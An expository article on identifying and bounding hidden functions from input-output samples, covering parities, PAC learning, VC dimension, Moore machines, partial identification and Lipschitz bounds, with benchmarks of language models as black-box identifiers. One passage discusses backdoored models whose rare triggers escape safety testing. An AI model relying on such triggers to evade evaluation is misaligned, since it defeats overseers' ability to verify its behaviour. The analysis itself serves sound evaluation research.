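# Bounding and identifying a hidden function from input-output samples

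## A function seen only through its inputs and outputs

Black-box identification is the problem of working out what a system computes from only a record of its inputs and outputs. Electrical engineers met it as a sealed box with external terminals, to which they could apply any voltage and measure the result. Computer scientists study the problem as part of learning theory. Anyone who uses a commercial AI model through a text interface also faces this problem, because the program runs on a company's servers, where the user cannot inspect it.

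The engineer Lotfi Zadeh named the problem in 1956. Gaines describes Zadeh's version in *General System Identification*. An investigator starts with a box whose behaviour is unknown, the set of inputs it accepts, and a class of models that is sure to contain a correct one. The investigator then tries inputs to find a model in that class whose responses match the box's on every input. The task depends mostly on having this class of models in advance.

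### Terms

The *hidden function* is the map from the system's inputs to its outputs. An observer can sample it but cannot inspect it directly. A function always maps the same input to the same result, so if the system has memory, the input must include its whole history. For a chatbot, the input is the entire conversation up to the reply. The language model maps this input to a probability distribution over possible replies, and the user normally sees one sample from it.

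Input-output access comes in two forms. With *passive samples*, the observer receives inputs drawn at random from some distribution, along with their outputs. With *chosen queries*, the observer picks the inputs and can use earlier answers to choose later ones. *Queries and Concept Learning* (Angluin, 1988) studies several kinds of query, including the equivalence query, which asks whether a proposed function is correct on every input. Ordinary interfaces can't answer equivalence queries. Here, "query" always means a request for the output at one chosen input.

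Before seeing any data, the observer also has to choose a set of candidate functions, called the *hypothesis class*. The members of the class that agree with every observation so far form the *consistent set*. Mitchell introduced this idea in the 1970s as the "version space", and the textbook chapter *Concept Learning and the General-to-Specific Ordering* uses it to describe learning as starting with the whole class and removing every function that an observation contradicts.

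### Eight inputs, five observations

A box that accepts three bits and returns one has 2³ = 8 possible inputs. A function assigns 0 or 1 to each input, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible functions. How much an observer learns from seeing the outputs for five of the eight inputs depends on the hypothesis class. The table below shows the size of the consistent set under three such classes.

The widest class contains all 256 functions. A *parity function* returns 1 exactly when a fixed subset of the bits contains an odd number of ones. Three bits have 8 subsets, so there are 8 parities, including the one for the empty subset, which always returns 0. A *conjunction* returns 1 exactly when certain bits have certain values, for instance when the first bit is 1 and the third is 0. It can require each bit to be 1, require it to be 0 or leave it free, so there are 27 conjunctions. Adding the function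 that always returns 0 brings the class to 28.

| Input | Output | Candidates left, any function (256) | Candidates left, parities (8) | Candidates left, conjunctions (28) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 0 | 128 | 8 | 20 |
| 001 | 1 | 64 | 4 | 4 |
| 010 | 0 | 32 | 2 | 4 |
| 011 | 1 | 16 | 2 | 2 |
| 100 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 0 |

With no restriction on the function, each observation fixes one output and halves the set of candidates. Eight functions remain at the end, one for each way of filling in the outputs for 101, 110 and 111. On each of those inputs, four of them return 0 and four return 1. *Concept Learning and the General-to-Specific Ordering* explains that, for any unseen input, each remaining function has a counterpart that differs from it only on that input and also fits the observations. The remaining functions therefore split evenly on every unseen input. Another observation would not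 help predict the outputs still unseen. The lecture *Is Learning Feasible?* uses the same eight inputs with six seen, and the four remaining functions still split evenly on each unseen input.

Betting that the apparent pattern in the five outputs will continue may be sensible, but the bet rests on a preference for simple functions that the observer had before seeing the data. Gaines makes this point about identification in general. When several models fit the data equally well, the choice among them depends on an ordering of models by simplicity, and that ordering is arbitrary until the investigator has a purpose that justifies it.

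The parity column uses the same observations as the column beside it, but here they identify the function instead of leaving an exact tie. The input 000 gives no information, since every parity returns 0 on it. The output for 001 shows that the third bit belongs to the subset, and the output for 010 shows that the second does not. Those two outputs already determine the output for 011, so it adds nothing. The output for 100 shows that the first bit belongs, which leaves only the parity of the first and third bits. The observer can now state the outputs for 101, 110 and 111 (0, 1 and 0) without having seen them.

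The conjunction column ends at zero because no conjunction fits all five observations. The observer learns that either the hidden function is not a conjunction or somebody misreported an output. If somebody misreported an output, striking out the functions it contradicts permanently removes the true one.

An observer cannot always detect a wrong class this way. Suppose the box computes the parity of the first and third bits on seven inputs and returns the opposite value on 111. The five observations are unchanged, so the parity column still ends with one candidate, and an observer who trusts the class will confidently predict the wrong value for 111. Narrowing the consistent set to one member therefore does not confirm the class, although an empty set would rule it out.

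### Parity on twenty bits

Three bits are too few to show what happens when an observer cannot try every input, so from here on we use a larger version of the same example, parity functions on 20 bits. For each subset S of the positions 1 to 20, the function f_S returns 1 if the bits in those positions contain an odd number of ones, and 0 otherwise.

There are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 inputs and the same number of parities, one for each subset. Different subsets give different functions, because the output on an input with a single 1 shows whether that 1's position belongs to S. The unrestricted class on 20 bits has 2 to the power 1,048,576 members, a number with 315,653 digits, so assuming that the function is a parity rules out nearly all of them before the first observation.

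Parities are convenient because the outputs for some inputs can determine the outputs for others. *Toward Attribute Efficient Learning Algorithms* describes the standard method, which treats each observation as a linear equation in arithmetic modulo 2, where 1 + 1 = 0. The unknowns are the 20 yes-or-no facts about which positions belong to S. *Noise-Tolerant Learning, the Parity Problem, and the Statistical Query Model* makes the equivalent point that if an input is the bitwise sum of inputs already seen, its output is the sum of their outputs. For example, suppose S is {2, 5, 11}. An input with ones at positions 2 and 7 returns 1, and so does an input with ones at 7 and 11. Their bitwise sum has ones at 2 and 11, so its output must be 1 + 1 = 0. This reasoning requires reliable outputs. If some are wrong at random, learning a parity from random inputs becomes a problem that *Approximating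 the Number of Relevant Variables in a Parity Implies Proper Learning* (2024) counts among the most long-standing challenges in learning theory.

Two different parities also disagree on exactly half of all inputs, or 524,288 of them. At least one position belongs to one parity's subset but not the other's. Flipping the bit at that position changes one parity's output but not the other's, so the inputs form pairs with one agreement and one disagreement in each. A few uniformly random inputs are therefore usually enough to tell two parities apart.

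### Three questions that people run together

"What does this box do?" can mean at least three things, and the evidence that answers one of them may leave the others open.

Identification means determining which function the hidden one is. It succeeds when the consistent set has shrunk to one function, or to a group of functions that the observer treats as equivalent. The next section covers how many observations this takes and when it is possible at all.

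*Bounding* means stating a set or an interval that must contain the hidden function, or some property of it, given the assumptions. An observer can often determine a property of the function long before identifying the function itself. Suppose that a box computes the parity of some subset of its 20 input bits, and that the observer has seen it return 1 on one input. Half of the possible parities would have returned 0 on that input, so 524,288 candidates remain. Each of them returns 1 on exactly half of all inputs, because the only parity that doesn't is the empty one, which always returns 0 and has been ruled out. After one observation, the observer knows how often the box returns 1 but not which of the remaining functions it computes.

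A hidden function can also be bounded one input at a time. The running example in *Concept Learning and the General-to-Specific Ordering* concerns the days on which Aldo enjoys his water sport. Six weather attributes distinguish 96 possible days, and 973 different conjunctions could describe his taste. After four recorded days, six conjunctions remain consistent with the data. All six predict that he will enjoy a certain sunny, warm day with a strong wind and will not enjoy a certain cold, rainy one. For a warm, sunny day with a light wind, three predict that he will enjoy it and three that he will not. An observer who only wants to know about the first two days can stop there, while the third day is a good query for one who wants to narrow the set further. Gaines observes that people control complex systems rather well on crude knowledge, so the less demanding goal of bounding the function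 is often the right one.

*Has a known function been altered?* Here the observer starts with a *reference function* that has been published, tested or written down, and suspects that the box computes a changed version of it. The changes the observer considers possible form the *modification class*, which has the same role as the hypothesis class in identification and matters as much. If the reference is a 20-bit parity and the only possible change is a swap for another parity, a single random input has an even chance of exposing the swap. If the change may be a flipped output on just one of the 1,048,576 inputs, that chance falls to one in 1,048,576. One confirmed discrepancy proves that the function has been altered, though it may give very little information about where else the two functions differ.

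### The disagreement rate depends on the inputs

Let f be a hidden function made by altering a reference function g. The *trigger set* is the set of inputs on which f and g give different outputs. The usual measure of how much the alteration matters is the *disagreement rate*, Pr[f(x) ≠ g(x)], which is the probability that an input x drawn from a stated distribution D falls in the trigger set.

The rate at which two functions disagree depends on the input distribution D, so any report of the rate should include D. Suppose one function computes the parity of 20 bits, and a second does the same but flips its output whenever the first ten bits are all ones. The other ten bits can take any value, so the functions disagree on 2¹⁰ = 1,024 of the 1,048,576 possible inputs. If all inputs are equally likely, the disagreement rate is about 0.1 per cent. If the first ten bits are always ones, the rate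 is 100 per cent, and if the first bit is always zero, the rate is zero. Knowing that two functions agree 99.9 per cent of the time under one distribution therefore doesn't tell us how often they agree under another.

Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, bases an analysis of AI testing on this gap. In his formal model, triggers have a probability of at most ε among the test inputs and at least δ among the inputs the system receives in use, with δ larger than ε. One of his examples is a self-driving car whose test data contain very little snow. An owner in a snowy region drives on nearly every trip in conditions that the tests barely covered. This can happen without anyone hiding anything, and the test results may be accurate for the roads the testers drove.

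### When the hidden function is an AI model

Language models add a difficulty that the parity and snow examples don't show. The hidden function returns a distribution, but the observer sees only a draw from it, so a single answer rules out only those candidates that could never have produced it. If two models answer a yes-or-no question with "yes" 50 and 51 per cent of the time, one "yes" is compatible with both. Telling them apart from this question alone, with a 5 per cent risk of error either way, takes roughly 27,000 repetitions. Checking whether single answers match is unreliable, since even two draws from the same 50-50 model differ half the time. Gaines noted that for random systems in general, it no longer makes sense to require identical responses, and the investigator has to work with degrees of approximation.

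We therefore have to compare distributions. A common measure, which Srivastava also uses, is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to any set of outputs. For the two models above it is 0.01. His basic set-up is much more extreme. The safe and unsafe models have identical distributions except on the trigger set, where their outputs do not overlap at all (he later relaxes this). Real alterations can be less clear-cut, with a slight shift on a great many inputs and no distinct trigger.

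Nobody can write down a hypothesis class for a large language model that is as small as the parities and be sure that it contains the model. An observer who knows the architecture could use the class of all possible weight settings, but that class includes networks with backdoors, meaning behaviour that a rare input switches on. Srivastava cites research that has documented backdoors in language models. This observer can therefore guarantee little more than an observer in the column with 256 functions.

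Different people want to know different things about a model. A safety evaluator wants to use test prompts to bound how often the model will do harm once it is in use. A customer who chose a model because of its published test results wants to know whether the company is still serving that model, which is a question about alteration. A researcher who hopes to explain the model wants something closer to identification. These people may also have different access to the model. Srivastava distinguishes three kinds of evaluator. A passive evaluator sees outputs on randomly drawn test inputs, an adaptive one chooses each query after seeing the previous answers, and one with *white-box access* can also inspect the model's parameters.

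## When a function can be identified

Researchers use four standards for identifying a hidden function. The first requires a finite set of samples that rules out every other candidate. The second requires the observer to settle on the right function, even if the observer can't tell that it's right. The third requires only a function that is probably almost right. The fourth requires the exact function, but lets the observer choose which inputs to try. The same function can be easy to identify by one standard and hopeless by another.

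### Exact identification from finite data

The strictest standard requires the consistent set to shrink to a single function after finitely many observations. Polynomials are the textbook case. If the observer knows that the hidden function is a polynomial of degree at most d, and the box reports its values exactly, then the values at any d + 1 different inputs determine it. If two such polynomials agreed at all d + 1 inputs, their difference would have degree at most d but at least d + 1 roots, so it would have to be the zero polynomial.

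A box returns 1, 3 and 7 for the inputs 0, 1 and 2. If an observer knows that the function is a polynomial of degree two or less, it must be x² + x + 1, so the output for 3 is 13. If the function could also be a cubic, x² + x + 1 + c·x(x − 1)(x − 2) fits the same three values for every number c. The output for 3 is then 13 + 6c, which can be any number.

Parities on 20 bits also meet this standard with little data, since the 20 inputs that contain a single 1 show which bits the parity includes. Nineteen queries are too few, because 19 yes-or-no answers can form only 524,288 patterns, and there are 1,048,576 parities. An observer who receives uniformly random inputs needs about 21.6 on average, since a random input is rarely a sum of earlier ones until the observer has nearly finished.

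### Identification in the limit

E. Mark Gold proposed a weaker standard in *Language Identification in the Limit* (1967). His learner receives an endless stream of data and makes a guess after each item. The learner succeeds if, from some point on, every guess is the same correct one, but it does not have to detect when it has reached that point.

If the degree of the polynomial has no limit, no finite record can identify the function, because polynomials of higher degree always fit the same points. But an observer who always guesses the lowest-degree polynomial that fits will be right from the (d + 1)th point onwards, where d is the true degree. For the box above, the observer guesses x² + x + 1 after three points and never changes the guess. Even after a hundred more points confirm this guess, the observer can't rule out a polynomial of degree 103 that fits all 103 points and gives a different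 value at the next input.

A similar method works for any class whose members a program can list and evaluate. The observer goes down the list and guesses the first function that fits the data so far. If the stream eventually covers every input, the data will contradict every wrong function listed before the true one. Only finitely many functions come before it, so the guess eventually settles on the true function.

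Gold also proved that some learners cannot succeed even by this standard. He was mainly interested in language, where a learner may hear only sentences that belong to the language and never be told that a string does not belong. Suppose the class contains one infinite language and all the finite ones. An adversary can present strings from a small finite part of the infinite language until the learner guesses that part, then add another string and wait for the learner to guess the larger part, and so on forever. The whole stream presents the infinite language, but the learner never stops changing its guess. An observer whose box answers both yes and no avoids this problem but still cannot know when to stop testing.

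### Approximately correct learning

Leslie Valiant's *A Theory of the Learnable* (1984) lets the observer stop sampling if some error is allowed. The observer sees inputs drawn at random from a distribution D, with their outputs, and then proposes a function. With probability at least 1 − δ, the proposed function must disagree with the hidden one at a rate of at most ε on inputs drawn from D. Researchers call this *probably approximately correct* (PAC) learning. Valiant also required the computation to take a feasible amount of time, which is a separate difficulty.

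For a finite class H, a short argument gives a sufficient number of samples. A function whose disagreement rate exceeds ε matches the hidden function on one random input with probability below 1 − ε. It matches on all of m independent inputs with probability below (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). The chance that any such function in the class survives is therefore at most |H|e^(−εm), where |H| is the number of functions in H. This chance is no more than δ once

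m ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

For the 20-bit parities, with ε and δ both at 0.01, the formula gives 1,847 samples. If the inputs are uniformly random, 27 samples are enough to identify the parity exactly with 99 per cent confidence, because any two parities disagree on half of all inputs. The larger number also covers distributions under which two parities almost never differ. For the class of all functions on 20 bits, the formula gives about 73 million samples, roughly seventy times the number of inputs, so the observer would do better to record the output for every input.

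Computer programs form an infinite class, so this formula does not apply to them directly. Chan and Cotterell (2026), in *Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors*, use a version that gives each program f a prior probability p(f) before any data arrive. With probability at least 1 − δ, every program that matches the hidden one on N random inputs has a disagreement rate of at most (ln(1/p(f)) + ln(1/δ)) / N. For a program with a prior probability of one in a million that matches on 1,000 inputs, the bound is 1.8 per cent at 99 per cent confidence. Chan and Cotterell accept approximate agreement partly because no algorithm can decide, for every pair of programs, whether they agree on all inputs.

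Learning a function approximately can be trivial even when identifying it exactly is very hard. For example, a function on 20 bits might return 1 at a single unknown input and 0 everywhere else. If all inputs are equally likely, an observer who guesses "always 0" without looking at any data has less than a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong on a given input.

### VC dimension

The size of a class is a crude guide to how much data is needed to learn it, since some infinite classes are easy to learn. Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis introduced a better measure, the *VC dimension*, in 1971. A class *shatters* a set of inputs if, for every way of assigning 0s and 1s to those inputs, some function in the class returns those outputs. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set the class shatters, or infinity if there is no largest.

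A *threshold function* returns 0 below some cut-off and 1 at or above it. Either output is possible at a single input, but no threshold function returns 1 at a lower input and 0 at a higher one, so the class has VC dimension 1, even when the cut-off can be any real number. The 20-bit parities have dimension 20. They can give any combination of outputs on the 20 inputs that contain a single 1, but shattering 21 inputs would take 2²¹ functions, twice as many as there are. The functions that return 1 at exactly one input have dimension 1, because none of them returns 1 at two inputs.

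The number of adjustable parameters can be misleading here. The functions that return 1 whenever sin(ωx) is positive have only one parameter, ω, but their VC dimension is infinite.

When the observer knows nothing about D, the number of random samples needed for approximate learning depends on the VC dimension. The number grows roughly in proportion to the dimension divided by ε, and if the dimension is infinite, no number of samples is enough for every distribution. This is because the outputs on one part of a shattered set give no information about the outputs on the rest, so an observer whose sample misses half of the set can only guess the outputs on that half.

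VC dimension does not determine how many queries exact identification takes. Threshold functions and functions with a single 1 both have VC dimension 1, but identifying them takes very different numbers of queries.

### Exact learning from chosen queries

Angluin's 1988 work on queries requires the observer to identify the hidden function exactly, and it counts the queries needed. Suppose that the 1,048,576 inputs on 20 bits are numbered in order and that the hidden function is a threshold with an unknown cut-off. The observer can find the cut-off in twenty queries by asking about the middle input, learning which half contains the cut-off, and repeating. About 530 random samples would locate the cut-off to within one per cent of the inputs, with 99 per cent confidence. To find it exactly from random samples, the observer would have to draw the two inputs on either side of it, which takes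 about 1.6 million draws on average.

The class of functions that output 1 on exactly one input is the same size as the class of parities, but a query that returns 0 removes only one candidate. The observer needs 1,048,575 queries in the worst case, when only one input is left untested, and about half that on average. No order of queries is better than another, because every untested input is equally likely to be the one that returns 1.

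Chan and Cotterell's analysis helps to explain the gap. They rate a query by the number of bits its least informative answer would provide. When all candidates are equally likely, a well-chosen query about a parity or a threshold guarantees one bit, and 20 bits are enough to pick out one function from 1,048,576. The first query about a function that outputs 1 for only one input guarantees about 1.4 millionths of a bit. They show that if every answer provides at least γ bits, the number of queries is at most roughly log₂(1/p)/γ, where p is the prior probability of the hidden function. The permitted error ε does not appear in this bound, whereas the number of random samples grows in proportion to 1/ε.

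Equivalence queries would make it easy to identify the function that returns 1 on a single input. The observer could propose "always 0" and would receive that input as the counterexample. Angluin pointed out that an observer without these queries can check a proposal on random inputs instead. A proposal that passes enough of these checks is probably approximately correct, which meets Valiant's standard but falls short of exact identification.

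### Specifying sets

A *specifying set* for a function is a smallest set of inputs whose outputs distinguish it from every other function in its class. Someone who knows the hidden function could use these examples to prove which function it is to an observer who knows only the class. In *On the Complexity of Teaching* (1995), Sally Goldman and Michael Kearns studied the size of the largest specifying set needed for any function in a class, which they called the *teaching dimension*.

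It takes at most two examples, one on each side of the cut-off, to prove which threshold function is hidden. For a function that returns 1 on only one input, that input is enough, though finding it may take a million queries.

If we add the function that always returns 0 to this class, each function with a single 1 still needs only one example to identify it. The constant-zero function needs all 1,048,576, because any input left out could be the one where the box returns 1.

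| Class on 20 bits | Number of functions | VC dimension | Size of specifying set | Chosen queries, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parities | 1,048,576 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Thresholds | 1,048,576 | 1 | 1 or 2 | 20 |
| A single 1 | 1,048,576 | 1 | 1 | 1,048,575 |
| A single 1, or constantly 0 | 1,048,577 | 1 | 1, or 1,048,576 for constant 0 | 1,048,576 |
| Any function | 2^1,048,576 | 1,048,576 | 1,048,576 | 1,048,576 |

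To identify a function exactly, an observer must query every input in some specifying set for it, so the number of queries is at least the size of the smallest such set. That size depends on the class of possible functions as well as on the function itself. The empty parity also always returns 0, and an observer who knows that the box computes a parity can confirm this with the 20 inputs that contain a single 1. A claim that a system never does something is a claim that a function always returns 0, and how much testing it needs depends on what else the observer can justifiably assume about the system.

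### Machines with memory

A box with memory poses a further problem, because an experiment can change what the observer wants to measure. The mathematician Edward Moore analysed such boxes in *Gedanken-Experiments on Sequential Machines* (1956). His machines have a finite number of internal states. Each state produces an output, and a fixed table gives the next state for each combination of current state and input symbol. The observer enters symbols and watches the outputs.

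Moore proved that an observer may be unable to find out which state a machine started in, even if the observer has the machine's full table and each pair of states can be told apart by some experiment. His example is a machine with four states.

| State | Output shown | Next state after input 0 | Next state after input 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 4 | 3 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

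Suppose the machine shows 0, so it is in state 1, 2 or 3, and the observer must type either 0 or 1. If the observer types 0, states 1 and 3 both lead to state 4, and nothing that happens later can reveal which of them the machine started in. If the observer types 1, states 1 and 2 both lead to state 3, and those two can no longer be told apart. An observer who can return the machine to the same starting state avoids the problem by running it twice, once with each symbol.

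Experiments can identify a machine only up to equivalent behaviour, because some differences between machines never show up in the outputs. Calude, Calude and Khoussainov (1996), in *Deterministic Automata*, give the example of a one-state machine that always shows 0 and a two-state machine whose states both show 0, which no experiment can tell apart. They prove that merging all the states that experiments cannot distinguish gives a smallest machine with the same behaviour, and that this machine is unique except for the names of its states.

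Even that much requires a limit on the number of states. If a box has shown 0 for 1,000 steps, it may be a machine that always shows 0, or it may have enough states to count 1,000 steps and then show 1. A longer experiment only raises the number of states the second machine needs. Without a limit, an observer who can restart the machine can still identify it in Gold's sense by working through a list of all finite machines, but will never know when the guess has become correct.

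With a limit of n states, the class is finite. If two machines within that limit behave differently, they do so on some sequence of at most 2n − 2 symbols. An observer who can restart the machine can therefore identify it, up to equivalence, by trying every sequence of 2n − 2 symbols. For seven states and ten input symbols, this means trying a trillion sequences of 12 symbols each.

This procedure is wasteful, but Moore used a machine built like a combination lock to show that no shortcut works for every machine. A lock with ten symbols and a six-step code shows 0 until someone enters the six correct symbols in order, and then it shows 1. A wrong symbol sends it back to the beginning. The lock needs only seven states, one for each number of correct symbols entered so far, from zero to six.

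There are 1,000,000 possible codes. Any experiment of five symbols or fewer produces only zeros, whatever the code is. If the observer restarts the lock before each attempt, each failed six-symbol attempt rules out one code, so the search can take 999,999 attempts, or about six million symbols. A thousand different attempts have a one in a thousand chance of success. Adding a seventh step to the code adds one state to the machine and multiplies the number of codes by ten.

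The lock has the same structure as the function with a single 1. To prove that the box always shows 0 and is not a lock, an observer has to try all million codes. Equivalence queries would again remove the difficulty, since the counterexample to "always 0" would contain the code. Angluin showed in 1987 that an observer who can use both equivalence queries and ordinary queries can identify any finite-state machine, with a number of queries that grows only polynomially in the number of states and the length of the counterexamples.

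### Language models as identifiers of black boxes

In *CodeARC*, Wei, Suresh and colleagues (2025) tested how well language models can do the observer's job. They hid 1,114 Python functions and gave each model ten initial input-output pairs for each function. The model could query more inputs, up to 30 pairs in total, and could submit up to two candidate programs to an automatic tester, which returned a counterexample if it found one. The best of 18 models, OpenAI's o3-mini, succeeded on 52.7 per cent of the functions. When the models could also see the function's real name, such as "is_palindrome", o3-mini's score rose to 59.5 per cent, because the name narrows down the plausible functions before any data arrive. The tester works like an equivalence query that can miss errors, so success is evidence that the candidate closely agrees with the hidden function but does not prove that the two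 are identical.

In *Investigating Advanced Reasoning of Large Language Models via Black-Box Interaction*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2025) built 96 black boxes of six types, including circuits, ciphers and moving objects. After 10 or 20 turns of exploration, a model had to predict outputs for new inputs, or in some tasks solve a puzzle or beat an opponent. OpenAI's o3 averaged over 70 per cent on most types of easy box and about 40 per cent on most types of hard box. In a separate test with three models, the researchers withheld all the answers until the model had made its last query. Scores on circuits and ciphers barely changed, so the models were making little use of earlier answers to choose later queries.

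A fixed list of queries is as good as any other strategy for identifying a parity, but for a threshold it would take many more queries than an adaptive strategy. On one circuit with eight input bits, o4-mini used eight of its ten queries on the inputs with a single 1, then got every test case wrong. Those eight queries would have identified a parity, but they give little information about how an arbitrary circuit behaves when several inputs are 1.

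An observer with the right data can also fail by using them badly. In *Are Large Language Models Reliable AI Scientists?*, Geng, Arumugam and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o up to 100 random observations of hidden programs, formal languages and equations. Its scores stopped improving after about ten observations, while a Bayesian algorithm, which weighs every hypothesis against all the data, kept improving. GPT-4o did better when it could choose its own queries. When the researchers gave it the same queries and answers as ready-made data, it did worse than when it had chosen the queries itself. The consistent set was the same in both cases, so the difference must have come from how the model used the evidence.

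The 2026 experiments include stronger models, but few of the experiments repeat the earlier tests. Chan and Cotterell returned to CodeARC with a method that weights a language model's proposed programs and picks the query expected to distinguish them best. With ten starting examples, accuracy rose from 29.9 to 41.5 per cent for Qwen2.5-32B but fell slightly for Ministral-8B. The method often stopped too early on a wrong program because the models gave their top candidates too much initial weight. All six models tested were open and had at most 32 billion parameters, so the scores do not show what the largest current models could do.

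Yuh, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Model Discovery with Language Models*, tested Claude Opus 5.5 on simulated scientific laws. They gave it 20 observations and a list of 12 candidate formulas that always included the true one, a guarantee real investigators don't have. The model picked the true formula in 79.3 per cent of runs, compared with 84.8 per cent for a numerical calculation of how well each candidate explained the data. The results varied widely between tasks. On one set of ecological and statistical problems, the model scored 18.5 per cent and the calculation scored 63.0 per cent, while on a set of altered physical laws, the model scored 90.0 per cent and the calculation scored 78.6 per cent.

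Yuh and colleagues also separate prediction from identification. A quadratic formula whose squared term is zero predicts a linear law perfectly, but an observer who reports "quadratic" has not identified the law. Many other tests score only the predictions. In one task in *Learn2Play Bench* (2026), AI agents probe an unfamiliar machine with a hidden state and then predict its outputs. Eight combinations of model and agent software, using Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Kimi K3, all reached the reference score at least once in every trial, on average by their second episode. This score shows that an agent can predict the machine's outputs on the test inputs, but it doesn't establish how the machine behaves on other inputs.

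*DiG-bench* (2026) consists of 70 games whose rules the player has to discover. Opus 5 beat 50 of them, and the weakest model tested, Qwen 3.6 27B, beat one. *Schema* (2026) records how GPT-6 Astra approached one of these puzzles, in which a hidden rule accepts some strings of the letters a, b, c and d and rejects others. The model first guessed that accepted strings end in "a", but dropped this when the game rejected "ba". It then guessed that they start and end in "a", but the game accepted "ac". After twelve queries it had settled on the rule that a string must contain more a's than b's, which fits all twelve answers.

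The results of the twelve queries also fit the rule that the string must contain at least one "a" and have different numbers of a's and b's. The two rules give different outputs for "abb", which was not queried.

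## What can be bounded without identifying the function

An observer who can't identify a hidden function can still bound any quantity that depends on it, such as its output at an untested input or the share of inputs on which it returns 1. Each function in the consistent set gives that quantity a value, and the *sharp bound* is the range from the smallest of these values to the largest. This is the narrowest range that is certain to contain the hidden function's value.

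In the earlier example of a box with three input bits, the observer had seen five of the eight outputs, and three were 1. If the box may compute any function, the other three outputs could all be 0 or all be 1, so the sharp bounds on the share of inputs that return 1 are 3/8 and 6/8. If the box must compute a parity, the same five observations fix the share at exactly 1/2.

### Missing answers

The economist Charles Manski developed a theory of such bounds, known as *partial identification*, from the late 1980s. One of his basic cases is a survey that some people don't answer. Suppose researchers have answers from 80 per cent of a population, and 60 per cent of those answers are "yes". The people known to say "yes" make up 0.8 × 0.6 = 48 per cent of the population. The share of the whole population that would say "yes" is therefore between 48 per cent, if everyone in the missing 20 per cent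 would have said "no", and 68 per cent, if they would all have said "yes".

The width of this interval equals the missing share. If the 60 per cent came from a random sample of 1,000 people willing to answer, its margin of error would be about three points, and the interval would widen to roughly 46 to 70 per cent. A larger sample of such people would remove the extra width but not the original 20 points.

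Many surveys would report 60 per cent. That figure assumes that the missing people would answer like the others, which the collected answers can't confirm. A weaker assumption, that between 40 and 80 per cent of the missing people would say "yes", gives an overall share between 56 and 64 per cent. Stronger assumptions give a narrower range but a less credible conclusion, a trade-off Manski calls the law of decreasing credibility.

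Some quantities have no useful bound. If the survey asks about income, a few missing billionaires could raise the average to almost any level. But the median can be bounded. If 20 per cent of incomes are missing, it must lie between the 37.5th and 62.5th percentiles of the observed incomes. It is at the lower limit if all the missing incomes are below it, and at the upper limit if they are all above it.

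The untested inputs of a hidden function correspond to the missing people. Testers of an AI model can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, so if the untested outputs could be anything, the interval runs from almost 0 to almost 100 per cent. To narrow it, an observer has to assume limits on how the function behaves between tested inputs, or choose the tested inputs at random.

### Functions with a limited slope

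Suppose the hidden function f maps numbers to numbers and its slope stays between −L and L. Formally, f satisfies the Lipschitz condition |f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L|x − x′| for every pair of inputs x and x′. Engineers use assumptions like this in *set-membership identification*, which keeps every function consistent with the assumptions and the samples instead of picking one.

A single observation f(a) = b then limits the output at any other input x to between b − L|x − a| and b + L|x − a|. With several observations, the output must satisfy all of these limits at once. At each x, the lowest upper limit and the highest lower limit form what *Lipschitz Optimisation for Lipschitz Interpolation* (Calliess, 2017) calls a ceiling and a floor.

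The ceiling and floor together form a sharp bound. If some function with slope at most L fits the data, then the ceiling also passes through every observation and has slope at most L, so it belongs to the consistent set. The same is true of the floor. Any tighter envelope would therefore exclude a function that fits the data.

If f(0) = 0 and f(1) = 1, then f(0.5) must be within L/2 of both 0 and 1, so it lies between 1 − L/2 and L/2.

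| Assumed limit L | Possible values of f(0.5) |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | none: no function fits |
| 1 | 0.5 |
| 1.2 | 0.4 to 0.6 |
| 2 | 0 to 1 |
| 10 | −4 to 5 |

With L = 1, the two observations identify the function on the whole interval, because it can only get from 0 to 1 by rising at the maximum rate all the way. With L = 2, the same observations allow any value of f(0.5) from 0 to 1.

If the measurements contain errors of at most μ, each upper limit rises by μ and each lower limit falls by μ. Errors of up to 0.1 would change the answer for L = 1 from exactly 0.5 to a range of 0.4 to 0.6. *Nonlinear system identification in Sobolev spaces* (Novara, Nicolì and Calafiore, 2019) proves that these bounds are the tightest possible. The paper applies the slope limit to the difference between the hidden function and a fitted model, which helps when the model captures most of the variation. In the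 example above, if the measurements were exact and the difference from the line y = x had a slope of at most 0.2, f(0.5) would lie between 0.4 and 0.6. The width of this range does not depend on the slope of the line.

An observer who needs a single prediction can take the midpoint between the ceiling and the floor, as Calliess does. The midpoint minimizes the largest possible error, but it has sharp corners, and its slope is a poor estimate of the function's slope. Novara and colleagues point out that a model can be accurate everywhere and still have the wrong slope. For instance, an error of 0.01 × sin(1000x) never exceeds 0.01, but its slope reaches 10. Controlling a machine requires knowing how its output responds to small changes in the input, so a bound on the output alone may not be enough.

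### Where the slope limit comes from

Data can refute an assumed slope limit L but never confirm it. If two outputs differ by more than L times the distance between their inputs, no function with that limit fits, which is why the row for L = 0.9 has no values. But even if every pair of samples is consistent with the limit, the function could still exceed it in a tall, narrow spike between sampled inputs.

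Novara and Milanese (2014), in *Control of nonlinear systems*, say that the only possible check is whether any function fits both the data and the assumptions. They suggest finding the smallest L that passes this check and using a slightly larger value. This is a reasonable estimate, but an envelope based on it is no longer guaranteed to contain the hidden function. With the two observations above, the smallest L that passes is 1, and an observer who used exactly this value would report f(0.5) = 0.5 with no uncertainty.

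Measurement errors can make a function look steeper than it is. If a function is flat, but the outputs at two inputs 0.001 apart have errors of 0.1 in opposite directions, the measured slope between them is 200. Calliess describes a correction that subtracts twice the largest possible error from the difference in outputs before calculating the slope, but adds that it is often unclear how to determine the largest error.

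### More inputs need exponentially more samples

The slope envelope works well for a function of one number, but the samples needed to keep it narrow multiply with each additional input. Suppose the hidden function takes d numbers between 0 and 1, changing each by at most t changes the output by at most Lt, and every sample returns 0. At a point whose nearest sample is a distance r away, where distance is the largest difference in any one input, the output could be anything from −Lr to Lr.

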